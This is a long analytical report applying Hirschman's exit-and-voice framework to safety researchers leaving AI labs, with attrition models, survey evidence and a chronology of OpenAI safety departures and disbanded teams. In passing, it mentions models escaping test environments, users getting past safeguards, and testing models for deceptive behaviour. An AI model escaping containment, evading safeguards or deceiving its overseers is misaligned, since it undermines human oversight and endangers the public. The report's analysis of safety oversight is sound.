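# Exit and voice among safety-minded staff at AI labs, and the effect on safety culture

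## Exit, voice and loyalty applied to AI labs

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs some people who think AI could cause enormous harm, up to human extinction, and a number of these people have come to think their own employer is taking too much of that risk. They can leave, stay and argue, or stay and keep quiet. Over the past few years, as Fortune (2026) noted, several researchers have left publicly and warned that the labs are racing towards catastrophe. Each such departure could make the lab less safe, leave the public better informed, or both, and it is hard to tell which.

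The usual vocabulary for this question comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* dealt mostly with customers and members of organisations. Exit means leaving the organisation. For lab staff, it means resigning unless this report says the employer dismissed them. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within by objecting, arguing, reporting or organising. Silence, which matters a good deal at labs, means staying without objecting, out of fear or because objecting seems useless.

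### The staff and their work

Safety-minded staff are employees who give unusual weight to severe risks from AI, whether or not they work on a team with "safety" in its name.

Those teams do roughly four jobs. They evaluate models before release, for instance by testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They compare the test results with the danger thresholds in the lab's own safety policy and advise executives on which safeguards a model needs or whether to delay its release. They investigate incidents, such as a model escaping a test environment or a user using prompts to get past its safeguards. And they do alignment research, studying how to make a model pursue what its developers intend and how to detect when it doesn't.

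Safety staff at AI labs act as internal checks. An internal check is a person, team or procedure inside a lab that can find, report, delay or stop a dangerous decision. Most safety staff can find and report a problem, but usually only executives or the board can stop a release. Much of the protection therefore depends on whether executives listen.

Many safety-minded people work outside a lab's safety teams, in security, policy or model training. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, was a pretraining researcher, according to MercoPress. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. If a member of an evaluation team resigns, a manager can see the gap in the procedure and try to hire for it. An engineer who used to ask awkward questions in planning meetings leaves no such vacancy when they resign, but the lab loses part of its safety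 culture, the shared habits that decide whether people report risks, take them seriously and act on them.

### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman thought that any firm, school or party lets its standards slip from time to time, and that the practical problem is how its managers find out early enough to recover. They can learn of the decline through exit, when customers stop buying or members leave, or through voice, when customers or members complain. Exit is impersonal and takes little effort. A manager can learn from a fall in sales that something is wrong, but often not what. Voice gives far more detail, but it takes more effort, it can fail, and it exposes the person who uses it.

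Exit and voice interfere with each other, as Hirschman illustrated with the Nigerian railway. It did a poor job of carrying peanuts from the north of the country to the ports, some 800 miles away, even though lorries competed with it over that distance. Hirschman concluded that the competition had made matters worse, although an economist would expect it to push the railway to improve. The merchants with most cause for complaint had switched to lorries and so had stopped pressing for better trains. Because the state covered the railway's losses, its managers barely felt the lost revenue.

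A lab with many applicants is in a position similar to the railway's. Its managers can replace a critic in a few months with someone who has not yet seen anything at the lab to object to.

Hirschman also argued that when quality declines, the customers who care most about it may leave first, even though they have the strongest reason to stay and complain. In an invented example, a free state school rates 8 out of 10 for quality, and a nearby private school charging $10,000 a year rates 9. One family would pay $4,000 a year for each extra point of quality and another only $1,000, so at first both stay at the state school. If the state school then slips to 6, the private school's three-point advantage is worth $12,000 to the first family and $3,000 to the second, so only the first leaves. The school thereby loses the family with more reason to speak up at meetings, since the decline took away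 $8,000 worth of schooling from that family and $2,000 worth from the other. If the price rose instead, the customers who valued the product least would leave first.

The worry about schooling also applies to safety at AI labs. The employees who mind a weakened safeguard most are the most likely to object to it and also the most likely to quit over it. If they quit at a higher rate than their colleagues, their departures change the make-up of the remaining staff, an effect called selective attrition. The argument depends on a better employer being available. An employee who thinks every lab is equally careless has nowhere better to go within the industry, and may stay. The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic created their own alternative.

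Hirschman also argued that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, even though exit itself can weaken it. A manager can safely ignore a complaint from someone who can't leave, but has a reason to listen if the complainant clearly could leave and would be missed. An exit threat is a credible prospect that staff will leave unless the employer changes course, whether or not anyone mentions resignation.

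Hirschman reconciled the two claims by arguing that an easy exit makes people less willing to speak up but gives them more power when they do. Voice therefore works best when leaving is possible but not too tempting. He defined loyalty as an attachment to the organisation that delays exit and so can give voice time to work. He compared it to a tariff that protects a young industry. Loyalty should be strong enough to hold people for a while but weak enough that they would still leave if nothing changed, since unlimited loyalty would remove the threat of exit.

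### Tests on employees

Psychologists who applied the scheme to the workplace added a fourth response, neglect, because people who neither leave nor complain may simply stop trying. *Personality and Work Situational Predictors of Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Roberts, 2004) traces the idea to a 1982 study of romantic relationships, and in 1983 Dan Farrell mapped all four responses as reactions to a bad job. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) gave the definitions that most later work uses. Exit includes quitting, looking for another job and thinking of quitting. Voice ranges from talking to a supervisor to whistle-blowing. Loyalty means waiting passively and hopefully for things to improve, and neglect means letting them get worse through lateness, absence, errors or lack of effort.

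Hirschman used loyalty to mean a feeling that could lead people to speak up, but in the 1988 scheme it means a kind of quiet. Michael Withey and William Cooper tracked employees over time in a 1989 test of the four responses and found that those who scored as loyal looked more trapped than supportive. An AI researcher who sees a problem, says nothing and keeps working hard would probably count as loyal on this sort of questionnaire. That is the behaviour defined above as silence, and it is a failure for a lab's internal checks, however diligent the researcher. Neglect is a different failure, since a neglectful evaluator may file an unreliable report.

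Rusbult and colleagues examined three factors that might push people towards one response or another: how satisfied they had been before the trouble started, how good their alternatives were, and how much they had invested in the job. Investment meant anything they would lose by leaving, such as seniority, friends at work or pension money that was not yet theirs. (The equivalent at a lab is unvested company shares, which the employee does not yet own.) One of their three studies surveyed unionised staff at a large communications company, of whom 473 replied. Staff with good alternatives, who could leave easily, reported more exit (regression coefficient 0.23) but also more voice (0.28), which appears to contradict the railway story.

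Another of the studies complicates that. Eighty students played newsroom employees for two hours while a supervisor gave them increasingly harsh feedback, and half of them knew they could switch to a better-paid task. On questionnaires, the students with this alternative again leaned more towards both exit and voice, though the effect on exit was much larger. At the end, each student had to choose one of four memos to send to the supervisor. Of the 40 with a good alternative, 16 asked for a transfer and 11 asked for changes, compared with 8 and 12 of the 40 without one. In the memos, then, a good alternative doubled exit but did not increase voice. The groups were small, the students were undergraduates with five dollars at stake, and the design prevented them from choosing both exit and voice. But resigning also rules out other responses, so the memos may be closer to a researcher's last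 week at a lab than the questionnaires are.

In *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, Rusbult and Lowery used a 1979 survey of US federal employees and found that satisfaction and investment were each associated with more voice and loyalty and with less exit and neglect. But in both experiments by Rusbult and colleagues, high investment, or having a lot to lose, encouraged voice mainly among people who had been satisfied beforehand. Their survey showed the same tendency, but too weakly to count. At AI labs, large unvested holdings may therefore keep disillusioned researchers from leaving without making them more likely to object.

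Voice is also much harder to predict than exit. Among the communications workers, the three factors explained about a third of the variation in exit but only 8 per cent of the variation in voice. Roberts offers a likely reason. In a survey of 156 professionals, circumstances such as job alternatives and fair treatment better predicted exit and loyalty, while personality better predicted voice and neglect. If that holds at labs, leaving depends largely on circumstances and speaking up largely on personality, so a lab that loses its few habitual objectors might not get objection back by improving conditions for everyone else.

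None of this settles Hirschman's second claim. These studies recorded how readily people would speak or leave, but not whether managers then changed anything, so they provide little evidence of how effective voice is. The wider research is no better. *Exit, voice and loyalty*, by Dowding, John and colleagues, reviewed three decades of work on the framework and called the results "somewhat disappointing" because the framework is more complex than it first appears.

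### Where a lab differs from a railway

The merchant in Hirschman's railway example escaped the bad service by hiring a lorry, but a safety-minded employee who resigns from an AI lab is still exposed to the harm in question, because it would fall on everyone, and mostly on people who have never worked at the lab or bought anything from it. For the same reason, the lab may never lose the customers whose departure would normally warn it of a decline. Customers leave when a product gets worse for them, and an AI model can improve in every way they notice while the checks behind it weaken. Detecting the decline therefore depends more on staff than it normally does in Hirschman's theory.

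Hirschman saw a version of this problem. A parent who moves a child to a private school still has to live among the state school's graduates, and in that sense never fully leaves. In such cases, he argued, the real choice is between voice from inside and voice from outside. He also argued that the more damage an organisation might do, the more its worried members feel they must stay to prevent the worst, so leaving seems least justified when things are going most wrong. His example was the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues tolerated their objections but could discount them, because everyone knew in advance what they would say. Colleagues could discount a safety team's objections in the same way, since its members are paid to raise them.

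Lab staff also tend to move between competitors. Fortune reported that Coxon spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hirschman argued that when several competing firms have the same fault, their unhappy customers can circulate among them indefinitely. Each firm gains about as many customers as it loses, so its managers see no reason to worry. Dissatisfied researchers could circulate among labs in the same way. But if one lab were clearly more careful than the rest, safety-minded staff would collect there, and managers at the careless labs would notice the loss. Many of the people who resign dispute whether any lab fits that description.

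In the basic theory, the customer leaves quietly, and the survey researchers classify quitting and whistle-blowing separately. But a researcher who resigns and publishes the reasons combines exit and voice. Such a resignation can remove an internal check on the lab and also inform the public. How much the public learns depends on what the researcher knew and what their contract allows them to disclose.

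Some people leave to continue safety work elsewhere. *Reflections on AISI* is an essay by a former DeepMind researcher who moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researcher had seen the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, assuming that most such research went better inside a developer, with its scale and deeper access to frontier models. In the essay, the researcher calls that assumption "a bad take", having found far more scope for independent research than expected, though some technical safety research is still easiest to do inside a company. If that is right, people who resign can still do safety research, but the lab has fewer safety researchers present when executives decide what to release.

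## Which staff leave, and how departures change who remains

Every lab loses some safety-minded staff each year through ordinary turnover. Their share of the workforce falls if they leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, or if the lab hires too few people like them. The hiring problem is much harder to see from outside because it can happen without any resignations.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has 100 staff, 25 of them safety-minded. Each year it loses 30 per cent of the safety-minded group and 15 per cent of everyone else, and it fills every vacancy. Only 15 per cent of the people it hires are safety-minded.

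In the first year, an average of 7.5 safety-minded people and 11.25 others leave, creating 18.75 vacancies. Only 2.8 of the replacements are safety-minded, so the lab ends the year with about 20 safety-minded staff instead of 25. The share falls to 17 per cent after two years and 11 per cent after five. The decline slows because a smaller group has fewer people to lose, and it stops near 8 per cent, where arrivals match departures. To hold the share at 25 per cent, the lab would need 7.5 of its 18.75 hires each year, or 40 per cent, to be safety-minded.

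For a lab of constant size, a short formula gives the level at which the share settles. Let s be that share, h the safety-minded share of new hires, a the yearly departure rate of safety-minded staff and b the yearly departure rate of everyone else. Then:

s / (1 − s) = (h / (1 − h)) × (b / a)

With the invented figures, the right-hand side is (15/85) × (15/30), or 0.088, so s is about 8 per cent. If both groups left at the same rate, s would equal h, and the lab would still fall to 15 per cent. So of the 17 points the lab eventually loses, ten come from its hiring and seven from selective attrition. The formula doesn't include the starting share, so a lab whose founders all feared AI would also end up at about 8 per cent, but it would take longer.

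The leading labs are growing fast. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported estimates by the data firm Zeki that research and engineering headcount has grown by roughly 97 per cent a year at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic. Suppose the invented lab doubles to 200 people in its first year, with the same departure rates and the same mix of hires. It takes on about 119 people, 18 of them safety-minded, and ends the year with 35 safety-minded staff, ten more than it started with, but their share falls to just under 18 per cent. If both groups had left at 15 per cent, the share would still have fallen to 19 per cent, so a count of resignations is a poor guide to who works at a lab growing this fast.

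### Why committed staff might leave first, or stay

The example holds the hiring and departure rates fixed, but the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that these rates depend on who already works at an organisation. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe his theory as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. In this cycle, an organisation attracts people who resemble its staff, selects the applicants who resemble them most, and loses those who turn out not to fit. Its staff therefore become more alike over time.

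Applied to a lab, this means that as safety-minded people become rarer, those who remain fit in less well and are more likely to leave, while applicants who share their views look elsewhere. In the formula, a rises and h falls, so the safety-minded share settles lower than the first year's rates would suggest. The cycle can also run the other way, and a lab that starts with many safety-minded staff may keep attracting more of them. In that case, the founders do affect where the share settles.

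The evidence for Schneider's theory is mixed. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* describes a test that used a standard temperament questionnaire and found no relationship between how alike people were and whether they left. That counts against the broad claim that organisations lose people with unusual personalities. It is weaker evidence about safety-minded staff, who would be misfits because of their beliefs about the employer's work. Temperament tests don't measure those beliefs, and a shy engineer and a sociable one can agree completely about whether to release a model.

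Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, give a reason to expect the opposite result. They built a mathematical model of a civil service in which some officials care about policy and others care only about the job. Officials can work to gain expertise that is useful only in their current post, and the legislature chooses how much discretion to give them. Discretion rewards only the officials who care about policy, giving them a reason both to gain expertise and to stay. The drawback for the legislature is that its experts have policy preferences of their own, since in the model no other officials become experts. Gailmard and Patty list secure jobs and control over policy issues among the conditions that keep such officials in their posts.

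On this view, a lab could keep its safety-minded staff by letting them decide, for example, which tests a model must pass or which results to publish. Authority over safety appeals mainly to people who care about safety, whereas a pay rise would appeal to everyone. By the same reasoning, a lab that takes this authority away will lose its safety-minded staff first, so more of those who remain will be people who never wanted it.

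Schneider's theory predicts that a safety researcher who is badly outnumbered but has wide discretion at work will drift away, while Gailmard and Patty's predicts that the researcher will stay. I know of no study of lab staff that separates the two, but Google DeepMind provides a rough parallel involving commitment to research freedom rather than safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some of them. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's hiring position worsened over the same period, and a former DeepMind engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had thought they were joining a research lab. That fits the idea that people who joined for the freedom leave when it shrinks. But rivals were offering very large sums at the time, and some of them may have left for the money.

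### What happens when officials disagree with a new president

Researchers can rarely observe an organisation whose leaders suddenly change direction while the staff stay the same, but American presidential elections create that situation on a fixed timetable. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) used the career records of more than three million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to see who left.

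In the working-paper version of their study, revised in 2019, Bolton and colleagues left out the defence departments and political appointees, nearly all of whom leave when the president does. They counted employees as leaving in the last year they appeared in the records. To measure disagreement, they used experts' ratings of each agency as liberal, conservative or neither, and treated an agency as mismatched when it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat. They estimated each person's chance of leaving in a given year, allowing for age, sex, race, education, length of service, occupation, agency and the local unemployment rate.

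About 6 per cent of all employees left in an average year, and a mismatch raised that by only 0.4 percentage points. The clearest effects were among the Senior Executive Service, the 7,000 or so top career managers who work just below the political appointees. Their departure rate rose from 7.7 to 9.3 per cent in a president's first year, or about 110 extra departures. In mismatched agencies it was a further 1.7 points higher by the third year, after which the effect faded. Bolton and colleagues estimated that 19.75 per cent of senior executives would leave over three years in an agency that suited the president, was a high priority for the president and had no change of administration. In a mismatched, low-priority agency during a transition, the figure was 25.85 per cent, nearly a third higher.

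Managers just below that level, by contrast, were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year. Bolton and colleagues suggest that they were waiting for the jobs their superiors had vacated. Bolton and colleagues also offer two explanations for why the mismatch effect wears off. Senior officials may regain influence as the appointees come to trust them, as Gailmard and Patty's model suggests. Or the people who left may have been replaced by successors who suit the new leadership better, as in Schneider's cycle.

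A weakness of the design is that it rates agencies rather than people. A Republican at an environmental agency counts as mismatched under a Republican president, though presumably pleased with the election result. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, avoided this problem by matching federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, which gave some indication of each individual's politics. They found no political cycles in the civil service. At any given time, a sizeable share of officials were working for leaders from the opposing party, and they stayed.

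Even in the study that found an effect, disagreement with the leadership raised departures by much less than the doubling in the invented example. If the lab's safety-minded staff left at 1.31 times the rate of their colleagues, the largest gap in Bolton and colleagues' estimates, their share would settle at about 12 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if they left at the same rate and 8 per cent if they left at twice the rate.

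Labs may well see larger effects than the government does. An official who dislikes a president can wait for the next one, and often has a pension as a reason to stay. A lab researcher has no election to wait for and may have offers from several rival employers. A researcher who believes the lab's product could kill everyone also disagrees with their employer much more deeply than an official who votes for the other party.

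### Departures from the labs since 2020

In the first large departure, OpenAI lost a group of like-minded people at once. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, a new lab with a stronger emphasis on safety. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, had been an engineer at OpenAI (Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*).

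The best-documented wave of departures came in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit that April. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate from August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Those who had left included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. John Schulman, another co-founder, had also left.

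Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, "just people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many of those who left agreed with him that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. Kokotajlo had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. He told Goldman he regretted not leaving sooner, though he thought he had probably done some good by staying.

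Several of these people kept working on safety elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike and Schulman had joined Anthropic and that Sutskever had founded his own company. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes his published explanation, "I think I can be more effective externally." The same article reports that a colleague named Campbell also resigned, giving Brundage's departure and the end of their team as specific reasons. One exit can therefore make another more likely, so a group can shrink much faster than its members' individual grievances would predict.

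The press reported fewer such departures in 2025. Gizmodo's timeline of OpenAI's safety leaders lists Andrea Vallone, who ran safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage.

In the summer of 2026 four people with senior roles in safety or ethics left OpenAI within about two months, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) confirmed:

- **Johannes Heidecke**, head of safety systems, left after a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that he had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024.
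- **Joshua Achiam**, chief futurist and former head of mission alignment, left after nearly nine years. According to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired, he told staff that no single incident had prompted the move and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.
- **Sandhini Agarwal**, who had previously led safety teams, left in July.
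- **Chloé Bakalar**, head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

Only Achiam's reasons and plans are clear from these reports, and even he made no specific complaint. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, and in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

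### Whether this is selective attrition

A list of people who left can't show selective attrition by itself, because safety-minded staff could be leaving at the same rate as everyone else. Figures from two data firms help with the comparison. SignalFire (2025) measured how many of each lab's recruits were still there after two years. Zeki, whose data Nolan reported, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The second column of figures below converts SignalFire's two-year numbers into a constant yearly rate of loss.

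| Lab | Recruits still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

These rates are high compared with the yearly attrition of about 9 per cent that SignalFire (2026) reported among engineers at twelve large technology companies. The comparison isn't exact, because new recruits tend to leave sooner than long-serving staff, but a safety researcher who quits a lab is leaving an industry in which many people quit.

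Even so, Kokotajlo's count is high. At 18 per cent a year, five or six of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff would have left in twelve months. By his count about 14 left, most of them in well under a year. Nolan reported that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had left the company. That is a similar fraction, but it took five years, even though rivals were competing hard for those people too.

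This is good evidence of selective attrition among one group at one lab in 2024, but Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and decided for himself who belonged to the group. The group had also just lost its best-known leaders and its main team, so its departure rate that year is a poor guide to later years. The evidence leaves out safety-minded staff in other jobs, whom nobody has counted.

The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret because OpenAI was losing senior people of every kind as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) and Axios together name seven executives from product, science, sales and operations who left between April and August, compared with the four from safety and ethics. Four out of eleven would be alarming if safety and ethics leaders held a tenth of OpenAI's senior posts but unremarkable if they held a third, and neither article gives the number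 of posts. One of Axios's sources described the wider set of departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, so some of the eleven may not have chosen to leave.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that researchers across the industry move for pay, for shares in a company that may soon go public, for computing power and for influence over what a lab builds. Some also expect AI to take over much of their work and want to use their bargaining power while they have it. A safety researcher can have all of these reasons as well as a worry about safety, and will probably mention the worry in public and the shares in private. Stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of why any one person left. A difference in departure rates between safety researchers and colleagues in other jobs would be better evidence, because both groups have similar financial reasons to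 leave.

Press coverage distorts the count of safety departures in both directions. Reporters cover a head of safety's resignation but not a database engineer's, so safety departures look more common than they are. But reporters mostly hear about people who are senior or who want to be heard, so they miss the engineer who loses faith in the lab's caution and quietly takes a job elsewhere. Zeki's data would include that engineer, but they don't record anyone's views, and they leave out managers and executives, who make up most of the safety departures reported in the press.

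Safety work can shrink even when no one leaves the company. When OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026, it moved all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A year earlier, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led the company's work on catastrophic risks, had moved to a healthcare project. Such people can still speak up in their new teams and may be as safety-minded as before, so the share of safety-minded staff may not have changed, though the amount of safety work may have fallen considerably.

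Zeki has compared the specialisms of people leaving and joining DeepMind, but not for safety staff. In the year to August 2026, 19.2 per cent of those who left specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6 per cent of those who joined, according to Nolan. These specialists may be a shrinking share of DeepMind's staff, but their number is probably still rising because about two people joined for every one who left. The same comparison for safety staff would settle much of the question of how departures change who remains. A lab could make it in an afternoon, but none appears to have published one.

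Arrivals matter as much as departures, and the labs still recruit people who care about safety. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had previously worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Some former staff also return. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2024 and co-founded a rival company, Thinking Machines. In 2026, Axios reported that she was returning to OpenAI, but to work on AI that helps to improve its successors, which makes her return hard to count as a gain for safety.

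Anthropic has gained most from movement between the labs. Fortune (2025), citing SignalFire, reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. Nolan reported that 25 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. If many of the people who moved to Anthropic were safety-minded, then Anthropic gained some of the safety-minded staff whom other labs lost, and staff are sorting themselves between labs by how much they worry about safety.

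That sorting may not last, even at Anthropic. When a lab grows by 152 per cent in a year, at least 60 per cent of its staff at year's end have been there less than a year, so its character can change even if hardly anyone leaves. A source told Axios that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was concerned that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission.

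## What a lab's internal checks lose when safety staff go

The selective loss of safety-minded staff makes a lab less safe only if their work is then done worse or not at all. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

### The Superalignment team, 2023–24

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, who also sat on the board, and Jan Leike. The company admitted it had no way of steering such a system or stopping it from going rogue, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run models. Alignment researchers need a lot of it because they test control methods on models they train for the purpose.

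Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. Its quarterly compute budgets were far smaller than the promise implied. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

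One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. On that last reading, the share the New Yorker reported was roughly on schedule. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab's capacity doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), a fifth of its original capacity would be 2.5 per cent of the total after three years. The pledge sounded generous in public but gave the team no quarterly figure to hold executives to.

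The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. By then it had lost Sutskever, one of its leaders. He had voted that November to dismiss Sam Altman and had given him the news. When Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he formally remained an employee until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the board crisis, while another said it had been bad from the start.

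Sutskever and Leike announced within days of each other in May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities before reaching a breaking point. He wrote in public posts that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes struggling for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

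Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. They said the company would focus much more on testing the models it was building than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That could well make the next model safer, but Superalignment's job was to prepare for models that nobody could yet test. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions about the missing compute.

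### What each departure takes away

Someone who has tested several generations of a lab's models knows things that rarely get written down, such as which alarming results turned out to be faults in the test. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that his three and a half years there made him, by his account, "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". A successor could read all 12 reports in a week or two but would probably have to work through several launches to learn what they leave out, which might take less than a year at the current pace of releases. Fast releases also make old knowledge less useful, since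 much of what an evaluator learned about a model from 2024 no longer applies.

Knowledge is hardest to recover when few people had it. A former OpenAI employee complained in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. In a lab like that, after one resignation there could be nobody left who knows that a commitment is overdue.

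If a post carries a role in release decisions, a successor can take on that role on the first day, provided the post is unchanged. When Heidecke left as head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head, WIRED reported. Jain reports to Mia Glaese, who now runs research as well as safety. Stan noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. Even with the same formal authority, an interim head whose manager also runs research may find it harder to delay a launch than an established head with direct access to the chief executive.

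OpenAI's leaders expected the opposite. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would bring safety staff into launch decisions earlier, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). That would help, because a lab can change a half-trained model much more easily than it can delay a finished one.

Advocacy for compute and staff is much harder to replace. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the Superalignment team with enough political capital to win arguments over its allocation. His standing came from being a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and a new recruit could need years to earn the same. A lab could reduce its need for such an advocate by reserving a fixed share of its chips for safety research each quarter. OpenAI's pledge might have done this if the company had spelled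 out the terms.

With Sutskever, the team also had a leader on the board. No successor could restore that alone, because a new head of safety has no say in who becomes a director. Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's reporting describes the board as now filled with Altman's allies. The loss is less clear for outside evaluators, the organisations that test a lab's models by agreement. Their agreements survive a resignation, but the evaluators may lose a contact they trusted to warn them when they were testing the wrong thing. There is little public evidence on how long such trust takes to rebuild, though months seems more likely than weeks.

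A lab also loses the example that an objector sets for colleagues. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, who resigned from OpenAI after Miles Brundage did, cited a shift in workplace culture since pivotal staff had left. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s suggest how much one objector can matter. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several accomplices in the room had given the same wrong answer. An ally who answered correctly cut the pressure to conform to about a quarter of its former strength. When the ally left partway through, participants made more mistakes, but the increase was smaller than when the ally stayed and began agreeing with the majority.

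The experiment is only suggestive, because judging lines for a few minutes is very different from challenging a product launch. Still, it raises the possibility that a researcher who resigns on principle does less harm to colleagues' willingness to object than one who stays and gives in. But people who join later never saw the objector's example, and at a lab that doubles in size each year they soon outnumber those who did. A successor can take over the objector's title immediately but has to build a record of objecting from scratch, so this loss is probably the slowest to repair.

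### The teams OpenAI broke up later

OpenAI has since disbanded two more teams concerned with safety and, by one disputed account, a third. These teams did different jobs, so the company lost different things when they closed.

| Team | Main job | When it ended | Where the people or work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | May 2024 | Other teams, mostly in research |
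| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | October 2024 | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Helping to keep OpenAI's AI safe, trustworthy and in line with human values | February 2026 | Other roles in the company |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | July 2026, by a report OpenAI disputes | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject |

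Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the world was ready for AGI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described his team as responsible for thinking about policies that would help both the company and society. The team gave advice and had no part in approving models, so OpenAI lost a source of candid opinion more than a barrier to release.

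*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that when OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment, it gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new post of chief futurist. Achiam left that summer, so within months the company had neither the team nor anyone in the post it had created for him.

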